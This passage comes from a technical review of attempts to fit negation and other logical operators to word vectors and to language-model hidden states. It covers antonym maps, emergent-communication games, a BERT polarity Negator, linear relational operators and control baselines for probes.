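Most of these high scores are weak evidence about negation. The measure of entailment that Lewis used here gives the same value for "A entails B" as for "not B entails not A", so the noun-alone scores had to stay level, apart from small differences due to random resampling. The multiplication scores are more informative because they depend on how the negated word interacts with the other one. They fell by almost nine points when the noun was negated, and Lewis had no explanation for the drop. With a second measure, which lacks this symmetry, multiplication beat the average by 11 to 17 points in all four conditions, so the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the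 measure.

### Networks that learn logic

The alternative to defining an operation by hand is to train a network on a task that requires it, as Socher and colleagues did with propositional logic. Hermann and colleagues objected that a non-linearity powerful enough to learn the desired behaviour can just as easily learn side effects.

In 2015, Bowman, Potts and Manning trained recursive networks to judge how two artificial logical expressions were related, for instance whether one entailed or contradicted the other. The tests included expressions longer than any in the training data, and the networks did well on many of these, although accuracy fell as the expressions grew. This is decent evidence that a recursive network can learn reusable connectives when its training data consist almost entirely of logic. It doesn't show whether vectors learned from ordinary text support such operations,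 because these networks learned their vectors and operations together.

### Learning "not" from antonyms

In *Learning to Negate Adjectives with Bilinear Models*, Rimell, Mabona and colleagues (2017) kept 300-dimensional word2vec vectors fixed and trained several maps to turn an adjective's vector into that of its antonym. They used about 20,000 antonym pairs from WordNet, a hand-made database of word relations. The simplest map was a matrix, y = Wx, and they also tried ordinary neural networks.

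Their main idea was to give the map the adjective's domain as well as the adjective. Turning "hot" into "cold" requires a change along temperature, which doesn't help negate "happy". For each adjective, they averaged the vectors of at least ten related words, excluding the adjective, and gave the map this average as a second input. Some models took the two vectors joined end to end. In a bilinear model, the domain vector instead determined the matrix that acted on the adjective, much as one truth value selects the matrix for the other in Grefenstette's tensors. This model is far more flexible than the single matrix, with 54 million weights (600 × 300 × 300) in its first layer alone, compared with 90,000.

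One test had 367 multiple-choice questions from a US graduate admissions exam, each with five options. For "piquant", the correct antonym was "bland". In another test, the map was given no options and had to produce a vector whose nearest word was an acceptable antonym.

The data split matters a lot. If "hot" was a test word, Rimell and colleagues left out every training pair that started with "hot", but could keep "icy" → "hot" and "burning" → "cold". In a restricted version, they also removed the test word's close relatives from the training data, so a map tested on "cold" was trained without "hot", "cool" or "tepid".

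| Method | Multiple choice, standard | Multiple choice, restricted | Nearest word correct, standard | Nearest word correct, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector left unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Matrix | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Matrix with domain | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Neural network with domain | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
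| Bilinear model | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Random guessing would score 0.20 on the multiple-choice test. Choosing the option most similar to the question word scored 0.50, because the wrong options were often unrelated to it. The matrix added only six points to this, and three in the restricted version. The second test is better for detecting a map that barely changes its input, since an adjective's nearest neighbour is rarely its antonym.

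The plain neural network is the clearest case of memorizing. It did as well as the matrix when the training data included related words, but its success at producing an antonym fell from 37 percent to 8 percent when the data contained none. Adding the domain prevented this drop. The bilinear model also lost some accuracy, but it still produced an acceptable antonym for about half of the words, which is impressive given how many weights it had.

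However, the models generalized by using a different negation for each domain. The best models depended on information about the argument, which logical "not" does not need. The domain vectors in the restricted version still came partly from WordNet. When Rimell and colleagues built them only from neighbouring word vectors, the bilinear model's multiple-choice score fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

Neither test applied a map twice, and it isn't obvious what the right result would be. "Talkative" has several antonyms, including "quiet" and "taciturn", and "quiet" is also the opposite of "loud". Even a perfect antonym finder could go from "talkative" to "quiet" to "loud".

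### Learning "not" from negated phrases

Fitting "not" to antonym pairs assumes that "not hot" means "cold". Aina (2017) avoided this assumption in the thesis *Not logical* by fitting "not" to phrases that people had actually used. Aina treated "not cold" as a single word, computed its vector from the contexts where it appears, and then applied the standard fitting recipe from the background section to pairs such as "cold" and "not cold".

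Aina fitted the matrix to 567 pairs and tested it on 29 others. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and observed vectors was 0.9 on the training pairs but only 0.38 on the test pairs. Elsewhere, the thesis reports that the observed vectors of the 29 negated test phrases had an average similarity of 0.52 with the adjectives themselves, so leaving the adjectives unchanged would have come closer to the target than applying the fitted "not". On the training pairs, leaving them unchanged would have scored only 0.45, so the operator had an advantage only on the pairs used to fit it.

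Overfitting probably explains part of this. In later work, Aina used vectors of 400 numbers. At that size, each output number depends on 400 weights and an offset, which is a lot to estimate from 567 examples. The test phrases were also more frequent than the training phrases, which occurred between 100 and 5,000 times. Frequent phrases such as "not bad" and "not happy" may have become set expressions with meanings of their own. The vectors of rare phrases cluster in one region of the space, away from those of the frequent phrases, and the matrix learned to move adjectives into that region.

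The matrix's largest entries ran along the diagonal, so it resembled the identity matrix, and its outputs stayed fairly close to its inputs. The adjectives nearest to its prediction for "not easy" were "difficult", "easy", "straightforward" and "impossible". For "not happy", the nearest three were "loath", "unhappy" and "unwilling". Aina takes these neighbours as a sign that some aspects of negation can be learned from usage alone. That seems fair, although many of the same words would also appear near "easy" or "happy", because opposites lie close together in this kind of space.

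### What "not" suggests in conversation

The fitted matrix kept "not easy" near "easy". Kruszewski and colleagues argue that this result, which a logician might count as a failure, is closer than logical negation to how people use "not". In logic, "This is not a dog" leaves everything else open, so "it is a wolf" and "it is a screwdriver" should be equally good continuations. In conversation, "it is a wolf" is far more natural. Negation suggests a limited set of alternatives, and the best ones resemble what the speaker has ruled out. *Activation of plausible alternatives in negation processing* reports a similar tendency among German speakers, who often completed negated sentences with another member of the same category.

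Kruszewski and colleagues chose 50 common nouns, paired each with various alternatives, and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible sentences such as "This is not a radio, it is a dad" were. The similarity between the two nouns' vectors predicted the ratings almost as well as the researchers estimated any method could. More elaborate methods, which accounted for the sentence and the negation, did only slightly better. On this test, then, the best simple model of "not a dog" is the unmodified vector for "dog".

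Exact logical negation does much worse. When Rodatz and colleagues compared Lewis's I − X with the same ratings, the correlation was negative, because the operation gives most weight to whatever is least like the original word. They improved the results by adding context. Their toy example has four things: an apple, an orange, a fig and a movie. "Not apple" starts as orange + fig + movie. People usually think of apples as fruit, so the method multiplies these weights by those for "fruit", which are 1/2 for apple, 1/3 for orange and 1/6 for fig. This gives 1/3 orange + 1/6 fig and removes the movie.

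With context, the correlation with the ratings rose to 0.635. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it was the best of 72 combinations of negation, multiplication rule and similarity measure, and the weighting of the context was also adjusted on the same ratings, but the change of sign is still convincing.

Applying I − X twice returns X exactly, but the improved negation, which follows I − X with context, loses this property. Suppose we negate the result again and keep "fruit" as the context. Subtracting from the identity gives apple + 2/3 orange + 5/6 fig + movie, and multiplying by the fruit weights gives 1/2 apple + 2/9 orange + 5/36 fig. "Not not apple" is now a mixture of fruit in which apple is only the largest part.

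### Does "not cold" mean "hot"?

Adjectives raise a similar problem, because many opposites have something in between. Water that isn't cold may be lukewarm. Aina, Bernardi and Fernández, in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*, measured where negated adjectives lie in a space learned from 2.7 billion words. For each negated adjective, they subtracted its cosine similarity to the original adjective from its similarity to the antonym. The score is positive if "not cold" is closer to "hot" than to "cold".

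| Type of pair | Example | Triples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms with different roots | cold, hot | 198 | −0.19 |
| – with a middle ground | small, large | 68 | −0.18 |
| – without a middle ground | dead, alive | 28 | −0.19 |
| Antonyms formed with a prefix | happy, unhappy | 185 | −0.04 |
| – one negation | not happy | 157 | −0.03 |
| – two negations | not unhappy | 28 | −0.06 |

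Every average is negative, so "not cold" is typically closer to "cold" than to "hot". This fits the view that negation weakens an adjective without reversing it, but the third row is a reason for caution. Someone who isn't dead is alive, yet the nearest adjectives to "not dead" were "dead" and "half-dead", with "alive" third. The vectors evidently reflect the situations in which people say "not dead", which needn't match what the phrase implies. Aina and colleagues point out that speakers may choose a negation to be polite or to contradict an expectation. The third row is also based on only 28 triples, and the three annotators often disagreed about which pairs have a middle ground.

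In the last row, "not unhappy" was closer to "unhappy" than to "happy", although it should have been especially close to "happy" if two negations cancelled out. The difference between one negation and two was not significant. People often say "not unhappy" because "happy" would be too strong, as J_μ predicts. An operator that reproduced this usage perfectly would fail the test N²f = f, and forcing it to be an involution would make its predictions about usage worse.

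Negating a whole sentence adds a further ambiguity, because it isn't clear which word the negation targets. "Bob did not drive to Oxford by car" might suggest that Alice drove there, that Bob went to London, or that he took a van. Shaikh and colleagues therefore propose representing a negated sentence as a weighted mixture of all the possible readings, each with one or more words negated. "Alice doesn't love Bob" has three possible target words and so seven combinations, and a sentence with ten such words would have 1,023. The weights depend on context, including emphasis and the surrounding sentences, so a map that receives only the original sentence's vector can't determine them.

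All these readings still agree that "Bob drove to Oxford by car" is false. The choice of score therefore matters for an operator fitted to statements. A truth probe tests the part of the meaning on which the readings agree, and it is fair to require that two negations cancel out there. A comparison of whole vectors also includes what the speaker was hinting at, and language doesn't follow the law of double negation for that part.

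## Operators fitted to the hidden states of neural networks

"Not" is much easier to define when a message has only one purpose. If a message only tells a partner which objects to pick, its negation should make the partner pick all the others, with no politeness or hints to account for. Andreas and Klein fitted "not", "and" and "or" to messages of this kind. For ordinary language models, the correct result of an operator is not as clearly defined, and the operators that researchers have fitted to them are harder to interpret.

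### A game with 64-number messages

In the game, a speaker and a listener see the same world, a set of 1 to 20 objects with attributes such as colour and shape, but only the speaker knows which objects are targets. The speaker sends a message, and the listener uses it to identify the targets. People had already played 273 rounds of the game and produced 4,170 descriptions, such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches", each paired with a logical formula.

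Andreas and Klein trained two neural networks to play together. The speaker's network encodes the world and the list of targets as a hidden state of 64 numbers, which is the message. The listener's network takes the message and one object at a time, and classifies the object as a target or a non-target. The networks trained on randomly generated worlds, without any human descriptions, and learned to play almost perfectly.

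Even when play is perfect, a message can have several possible meanings. If the targets are two green triangles, the message might mean "green", "triangle" or "exactly these two things". To find out which, Andreas and Klein kept the message fixed, showed the listener other worlds, and recorded its decision about every object. They treated the resulting table of decisions as the meaning of the message. A logical formula also yields a table, so they could compare a message made of 64 numbers with a formula such as "green and not a triangle", one decision at a time.

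They first checked whether the unmodified messages resembled human descriptions. The formula for people's descriptions of the same targets predicted 92 percent of the listener's decisions about single objects. It predicted every decision in 63 percent of worlds and in 35 percent of full tables. A "literal" theory, in which the listener accepts only objects that exactly match one of the original targets, predicted 74, 27 and 5 percent on the same three measures. So the messages often worked like general descriptions, which a logical operator could act on.

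### Fitting "not" to the messages

To fit a negation operator, Andreas and Klein looked for pairs of messages whose tables matched those of a formula and its negation. They used these pairs to find a 64 × 64 matrix N by least squares, applied N to messages from the test set, and gave the results to the listener. They did the same for "and" and "or", but with two input messages. The scores below show how often each theory predicted the listener's decisions after the operation.

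| Operation | Theory | Objects | Worlds | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| | Literal | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| | Logical negation | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| Or | Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| | Literal | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| | Logical disjunction | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| And | Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| | Literal | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| | Logical conjunction | 90% | 56% | 37% |

The 97 percent result for negation is strong because the identity baseline, the score for leaving the hidden state unchanged, is 0 percent. Each test message had the same table as a known formula, so an unchanged message would give the wrong decision for every object. An operator that barely changed its input could not have scored that high.

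The stricter scores are much lower because one wrong decision makes the whole world count as wrong, and one wrong world makes the whole table count as wrong. If errors were independent, an operator that got 97 percent of objects right would make no errors in 74 percent of worlds with ten objects, but in only 5 percent of tables made up of ten such worlds. The results in the two lower parts of the table suggest that real errors aren't independent. "Or" did slightly better than "and" on single objects but got only about half as many full tables right, so the errors for "and" must have been concentrated in fewer messages.

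The object score is enough to show that N captures something very much like negation, but not that it works as logical "not", which has no exceptions. N made at least one mistake on more than half of the messages. The test was also limited in range, because the same few colours and shapes kept recurring even though the messages came from new rounds. Andreas and Klein don't give separate scores for messages that were already negations. They do note that N roughly mirrored messages across a central point when they plotted the main directions of variation. N may therefore be close to an involution, but they didn't test this by applying it twice.

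### "And" and "or" as a matrix applied to a sum

For the two-input operations, Andreas and Klein chose the form Mf + Mf′, where f and f′ are the two messages, and fitted one M for "and" and another for "or". Since Mf + Mf′ = M(f + f′), the output depends only on the sum of the messages. The operator is therefore commutative for any M, so the data can't count as evidence for commutativity.

For "and", the object score is weaker evidence than the full tables. The literal theory predicts 81 percent of the object decisions, probably because a conjunction tends to fit few objects and the theory also predicts rejection for most objects. The identity baseline may be high as well. If two descriptions each fit half of the objects independently, leaving the first message unchanged would give the right decision for 75 percent of objects, and so would rejecting every object. Andreas and Klein don't report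 the score for either method. On the full tables, the fitted operator got 37 percent right and the literal theory 1 percent.

The additive form also conflicts with idempotence, the law that "A and A" equals A. Entering the same message f twice gives 2Mf, which equals f for every message only if M is half the identity matrix, and the operator then averages its inputs. "Or" obeys the same law, so the two operators can't both satisfy it exactly on the 64-number messages without being the same operator. The listener's decisions can still be correct, because its network is non-linear and can turn an in-between message into a clear yes or no.

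De Morgan's laws would have been easy to check. With these operators, "not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)" becomes

N M_and (f + f′) = M_or N (f + f′),

which holds for all messages if N M_and = M_or N. An analyst could compare the two products without collecting any more data, or give both results to the listener. Andreas and Klein had all three matrices but report no such test. They name nesting as a major open question. That leaves out the situation in which the theory predicts the most trouble for an additive "and".

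Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, went further in one respect by testing combinations left out of the fitting data. Their networks played a similar game with messages of up to five symbols, and their operators were small transformer networks. The "and" operator, for example, had to turn the messages for "red" and "triangle" into one for "red and triangle". In the version where speaker and listener saw different examples of a concept, the listener given the operators' messages was right 82 percent of the time on combinations from the fitting data and 70 percent on new ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. With the speaker's own messages for the new combinations, the listener was right 84 percent of the time.

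The operators thus generalized to some extent, but lost much of their advantage over guessing. The messages may partly explain this loss. One speaker's message for "green and triangle" reused symbols from "green" and none from "triangle", so there was no simple rule for an operator to learn. Mu and Goodman left nested concepts such as "green or (blue and triangle)" to future work.

### Reversing a verb's polarity in BERT

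Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, fitted a negation operator to the hidden states of BERT-large, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. Each hidden state is a list of 1,024 numbers. They used pairs of sentences such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car", and fitted the operator to turn the hidden state for "buy" in the first sentence into the one in the second.

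The sentences came from Wikipedia, and cleaning left 11,708 pairs for fitting and 2,927 for testing. No verb appeared in both sets, so the split tests whether the operation depends on its argument. An operator that had only memorized how "buy" changes would fail on "paint".

Kletz and colleagues trained two operators, a Negator that turns affirmative verbs into negated ones and an Affirmator that does the reverse. Both are networks with four layers of 1,024 units and non-linear steps between the layers, so the impossibility results for linear maps don't apply to them. Training minimized the mean squared error between the output and the target.

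They also trained a probe, using only real hidden states, to classify a verb as affirmative or negated from its state. On test verbs, it correctly classified 96.6 percent of the affirmative ones and 95.9 percent of the negated ones. After the Negator had processed the affirmative verbs, the probe classified 99.9 percent of them as negated, compared with 3.4 percent before. By this measure, the operator works on almost all new verbs.

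### The identity baseline

The distances give a very different impression. Kletz and colleagues calibrated their measures on several kinds of pairs, including the same verb in the affirmative and the negated sentence. That comparison is the identity baseline, because it measures how close the original state already is to the target. The last column of distances below is the KL divergence, which measures how much BERT's word predictions from the two states differ and is 0 if the predictions are identical.

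| What stands next to the target | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Same top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verb left unchanged | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Output of the Negator | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 81.5% |
| Output of the Affirmator | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 83.9% |
| Another token, same sentence | 0.30 | 0.50 | 8.17 | – |
| The same word, another sentence | 0.46 | 0.23 | 9.21 | – |
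| Random tokens, different sentences | 0.57 | 0.14 | 20.74 | – |

The Negator's squared error is more than six times as large as the error from leaving the verb unchanged, so its output is about 2.5 times as far from the target as the original verb was. This is surprising because training was meant to reduce the squared error.

Kletz and colleagues acknowledge that the operators do worse than the unchanged verb, but emphasize that the operators do far better than the other comparisons. This shows that the output still carries a lot of information about the verb and its sentence, but the input carried that information too. An operator that starts from "buy" can easily get closer to "not buy" than a random word does.

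The network's design may explain the result. It has to rebuild all 1,024 numbers after passing them through four layers, for verbs it has never seen, and small errors in everything unrelated to negation add up. The network could easily have matched the identity baseline if it had been trained to produce only a correction, which is then added to the original state. Adding a single fixed vector, the average difference between negated and affirmative states, would also have matched it, since on the fitting pairs this can never have a larger squared error than changing nothing. Kletz and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a vector, so it isn't clear whether negating a verb in BERT requires anything more complex.

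An operator can score well on top-word agreement without changing the polarity, because BERT's word predictions hardly differ between an affirmative verb and its negated form (a KL divergence of 0.05). The score mostly reflects whether the output preserves the rest of the state. Agreement was fairly even across verbs. Among verbs with five or more test sentences, the Negator had none with less than 20 percent agreement, and the Affirmator had three out of 277.

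A convincing operator would have to flip the probe's reading and produce a state closer to the target than the original. Both tests are needed because leaving the state unchanged scores very well on distance but fails the probe, while the Negator passes the probe but scores poorly on distance.

### What happens to a verb that is already negated

Logical "not" turns a negated statement back into an affirmative one. Kletz and colleagues tested for this behavior by applying the Negator to verbs from negated sentences and the Affirmator to verbs from affirmative ones. Each percentage in the table is the share of outputs that the probe classified as having the stated polarity.

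| | Affirmative input | Negated input |
|---|---|---|
| Logical "not" | negated | affirmative |
| Negator | negated (99.9%) | negated (99.9%) |
| Affirmator | affirmative (99.8%) | affirmative (99.9%) |

The Negator's output looks negated whatever the input, and the Affirmator's output always looks affirmative, so neither operator reverses polarity. Kletz and colleagues call this reinforcement, because the Negator pushes an already negated verb further in the same direction.

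The probe's mistakes also suggest that each operator pushes every state towards one polarity, whichever polarity the state starts with. Before either operator was applied, the probe misread 180 of the test states, for example by taking an affirmative verb for a negated one. Afterwards, 179 of the 180 had the polarity that the operator was trained to produce. If the Negator had instead reversed whatever polarity a state seemed to express, an affirmative verb misread as negated should have come out looking affirmative.

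Every pair used to fit the Negator ran from affirmative to negated, and such pairs can't distinguish a reversal from a push in one direction, as the theory section showed. The Negator's failure to be an involution therefore reflects how it was fitted, and is only weak evidence about whether BERT's states allow a true reversal. Training one operator on pairs in both directions would have been a fairer test.

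Kletz and colleagues write that the Affirmator undoes the Negator, so that "buy" passed through both comes out roughly as "buy", but they report no score for this. The claim is plausible for affirmative verbs but very unlikely to hold for negated ones. If the Affirmator makes everything look affirmative, a negated verb passed through both operators will probably come out affirmative rather than negated.

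They also tried to compute the Affirmator directly by inverting the Negator layer by layer. This failed because at least one of the Negator's matrices had no inverse, so it sends some different inputs to the same output. When they used the closest substitute for an inverse, the errors grew exponentially from layer to layer. An involution is its own inverse, so a network with no inverse can't be an exact involution on all possible states, though it might still come close on the states BERT produces.

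One could build an operator that reverses polarity by first reading the polarity with the probe, then applying the Negator to affirmative verbs and the Affirmator to negated ones. But the probe would then perform the logical part of the operation, and the two operators would only write the result into the state.

The Negator can still add the marks of negation to a verb's state while preserving most of the state's information about the verb, and it also works on new verbs. This result concerns polarity rather than truth, since none of these tests measured whether a sentence was true.

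### Using the Negator to fill in blanks

Kletz and colleagues also tried the Negator on a known weakness of BERT. BERT should fill the blank in "A beagle is a type of ..." with "dog" and the blank in "A beagle is not a type of ..." with something else, but it often predicts "dog" for both. They trained a new Negator on the hidden states at such blanks and applied it just before the step that predicts the word.

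The table gives two results for two of the four collections of sentences. The first is how often the top word was the same as for the affirmative sentence, and the second is how often it was the word that makes the negated sentence false. Lower is better for both.

| Sentence | Negator applied | Same word, SQuAD | Same word, T-REx | False answer, SQuAD | False answer, T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
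| Negated | no | 43.4% | 90.0% | 11.2% | 57.7% |
| Affirmative | once | 59.5% | 84.8% | 15.5% | 58.3% |
| Negated | once | 32.6% | 77.4% | 8.9% | 54.5% |
| Negated | five times | 9.5% | 25.3% | 2.3% | 19.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to whether the Negator can stand in for "not". Without the Negator, the affirmative sentence would give the same word 100 percent of the time, by definition. Applying the Negator changed about 40 percent of the answers on SQuAD, while writing "not" changed 57 percent. On T-REx, the Negator changed 15 percent and "not" changed 10 percent. The two effects are similar in size, but some random damage to the hidden state might also change a similar share of answers.

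The large improvement in the last row is misleading, because both scores improve when BERT avoids the false answer, even if its new answer makes no sense. After five applications, BERT completed "Birds cannot ..." with "property" and "Platonism is not named after ..." with "himself", though its answer for the beagle, "person", was true. A single application kept the answers sensible but rarely changed them, and BERT still produced the false statement that a beagle is not a type of dog. Kletz and colleagues conclude that the method can't be used to improve BERT's handling of negation, which seems right.

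The Negator's effects kept growing with repeated application, so it behaves more like adding the same vector each time than like setting polarity to a fixed value. If it set a fixed value, a second application would have no further effect. The Negator also changes other parts of the state.

### Linear maps for facts and word forms

Researchers have had more success with operators for relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The idea, known as linear relational embedding, goes back to work by Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001, in which a matrix represents a relation and turns the vector for one item into the vector for another. The affine operators of Hernandez and colleagues, introduced in the background section, have the form

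o ≈ βWs + b,

where s is the hidden state for the subject in an early or middle layer, and o is the final-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. W contains the model's derivatives, which describe how a small change in s would change o. These turned out to underestimate the effect of larger changes, so a factor β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, makes up for it.

The following scores show how often the operator's top token matched GPT-J's own, using only cases where GPT-J had the right answer.

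| Relation | Different answers in the data | Match with GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% |
| Adjective → antonym | 95 | 69% |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Person → father | 968 | 7% |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 6% |

Some of this success requires no operation on the subject. With β set to 0, the formula ignores the subject and always returns b, yet the operators still matched the model 17 percent of the time on average across relations, compared with 59 percent at the best setting. Two other simple baselines, decoding the subject's state directly and adding a fixed vector to it, also did worse than the full operator. The matrix therefore fairly clearly improves the match for many relations, though not for CEOs.

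Antonyms come closest to negation, and 69 percent is a good result for 95 different answers. But this operator approximates how GPT-J produces opposites after a prompt full of antonym pairs, which may have little to do with how it processes "not" in a sentence. The operator also takes its input from layer 8 and produces a last-layer state, so applying it twice would mean giving it a kind of state it wasn't built for. There is therefore no direct way to test whether two applications cancel out. Hernandez and colleagues list logical inference among the kinds of relation they didn't explore.

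Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested how well the matrix works without the added vector. They adapted a collection of word analogies with 40 relations and 50 pairs each. On 14 relations between word forms, such as "society" and "societies", the matrix alone matched GPT-J 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the full affine map. On the other relations, which concern facts and meanings, the matrix alone scored 40 percent and the full map 61 percent. In a test on the colours of things, using another model and several languages, the matrix alone scored 19 percent, the added vector alone 45 percent, and the two together 70 percent.

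So a purely linear map captures regular changes of form surprisingly well, and many semantic relations depend a lot on a constant shift. However, part of the score may come from counting a match on the first token as correct. The 50 answers for the relation that adds "un-" to adjectives have only seven different first tokens, so an operator that always produced "un" would probably do well there without negating anything. In a closer look at three relations, the operator gave the full plural for all 42 nouns, but for one of the others it returned 35 bare stems and only 7 full forms. A stem is close to the input, so the identity baseline matters here as well. Xia and Kalita could not test gradable antonyms such as "hot" and "cold", which would have been the most interesting case for negation, because of preprocessing problems.

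How far such operators generalize beyond the relation they were fitted to depends on the relation. Christ and colleagues found a group of antonym operators that worked on one another's relations. For example, an operator built from adjectives also gave reasonable results for nouns. Of the results in this literature, this comes closest to an operator that works regardless of its argument. They also found a group whose operators worked on one another's relations only because they all copy their input. If a theorem is named after a mathematician, its name already contains the mathematician's name, so an operator that returns its input will do well on any relation where the input contains the answer.

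In the same study, a small network learned to produce the matrix for an unseen relation from a vector for the relation's name. Among 50 arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", its matrices for unseen relations were right 96 percent of the time. For ordinary relations, the network succeeded only if it had trained on a relation so similar that the two matrices were interchangeable. Arithmetic relations form a regular series, so "plus 7" has neighbours on both sides. The logical operators "not" and "and" may not have such neighbours.

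Information may be present in linear form even when scores are low. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted affine maps directly, with more examples per relation, and tested them on new subjects. The maps had to find the answer's first token among the model's whole vocabulary. The score was the average of 1 divided by that token's rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Scores ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people, with companies at 0.58. The earlier method had struggled with names of people and companies, so the method of fitting probably accounts for some of the earlier failures.

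### Operators that obey laws

The most direct test of whether fitted operators obey algebraic laws uses family relations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out all facts about fathers and mothers, which the models could infer from the remaining facts about husbands, wives and children. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Some of those trained with a strong penalty on large weights also got nearly all the missing facts right, and the others mostly failed.

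Kim and colleagues then fitted a matrix M for each relation so that sᵀMo would equal 1 if o stood in that relation to s and 0 otherwise. In a successful model, these matrices picked out the right person in new families more than 95 percent of the time in the middle layers. In an unsuccessful model, their accuracy stayed near one third, which is what one gets from knowing the family and the relation but ignoring the subject. Maps that added a vector, or that followed the method of Hernandez and colleagues, did poorly in both models.

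This form makes two laws easy to state. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, transposing the matrix swaps subject and object, so the transpose of the matrix for "husband" should identify wives. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" should give one for "father", because in these families the mother's husband is the father. Kim and colleagues report that the matrices from the successful model pass both tests.

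That is better evidence of a reusable operation than a high score on each relation, because nobody fitted the flipped or multiplied matrices to the relations they had to predict. The same approach could work for negation. "Is the negation of" is symmetric, so flipping its matrix should leave it unchanged, and applying the matrix twice should lead back to the original statement. But the models were small, with 206 million parameters, and trained only on family trees, and even then the structure appeared in only some of them.

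### Newer language models

Searches of work published since January 2025 found no study that fits a general "not" or "and" map to the hidden states of a current large language model. Such a study may exist under a different name, but most recent work on negation looks for a direction instead. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reduced Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for pairs of affirmative and negated prompts to two dimensions, and found that a single direction at layer 11 approximately separated the two groups.

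*Similarity Is Not Logic* tested such a difference in an image-and-text model, using the vector from "X" to "not X" to rank images so that those without X would come first. The AUROC was 0.70, clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. The signal was strongest when the negation was worded "not a X" and weakest when it was worded "no X".

Even if a direction separates affirmative from negated sentences, an operator fitted to a model like Llama might either reverse each sentence's polarity or, like the Negator, push every sentence to the negated side.

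## Control baselines: how much of the accuracy belongs to the fitted map

A high test score can come from a regularity in the hidden states or from the fitted map memorizing its training examples. For example, if "dog" appears in both the training and the test sentences, the map can memorize that "dog" is a noun even if the network has no general representation of nouns. To estimate how much memorization could contribute, researchers fit the same kind of map to a task that only memorization can solve.

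### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging. A probe has to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb", using only that word's hidden state. The states came from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task keeps the sentences and the set of possible tags but changes which tag is correct:

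1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on these tags.
4. Score it on new sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the probe's score on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

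A word's grammar and meaning don't predict its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its hidden state and using the tag memorized for that word. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any others it tags correctly by chance.

| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
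| | with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so almost all of its extra capacity goes into memorizing. Even the linear probe, with only about 46,000 weights, memorizes a lot. It probably helps that a few common words make up a large share of any text.

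Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached its score by memorizing, but not that it did. A probe trained on real tags may learn something easier than memorizing each word, so low selectivity doesn't establish that the linear probe memorized 71.2 of its 97.2 points.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units, training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences, and penalizing large weights all raised selectivity on tagging with little loss of accuracy on the real task, but only at some settings. Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, switches off random parts of the network during training. It raised the linear probe's selectivity but slightly lowered that of the probes with hidden layers. Stopping training early did little to raise selectivity on tagging.

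They also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word has one fixed target wherever it appears: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 on this control and 92.3 on the real task, so its score on the real task is very weak evidence about ELMo.

### Why shuffled labels don't measure memorization

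Many recent papers use a simpler procedure. They give each training example its own random label, retrain the probe, and check that its accuracy on held-out examples falls to chance. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks in roughly this way, as random labels for inputs, without mentioning that every occurrence of a word must get the same label.

Hewitt and Liang's task depends on giving every occurrence of a word the same tag. Suppose "dog" occurs 100 times in the training data. A probe that remembers its tag will get the 101st occurrence right. If each occurrence had its own random tag, the first 100 would not help predict the next one, and even a probe with a perfect memory would score at chance on held-out data. Its accuracy on the training examples would show how much it can memorize, but papers that use this control usually report the held-out score.

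Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, trained a probe on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to separate reasoning problems from factual questions. On 400 prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.48 when the labels were random. Nabi cites the random-label result in reply to Hewitt and Liang's concern about memorization. But a classifier that only counted the words in the prompts, without using hidden states, reached 0.99. Vocabulary alone could therefore explain nearly all of the probe's success, a problem that the random-label control couldn't have revealed and that Nabi rightly calls a central limitation.

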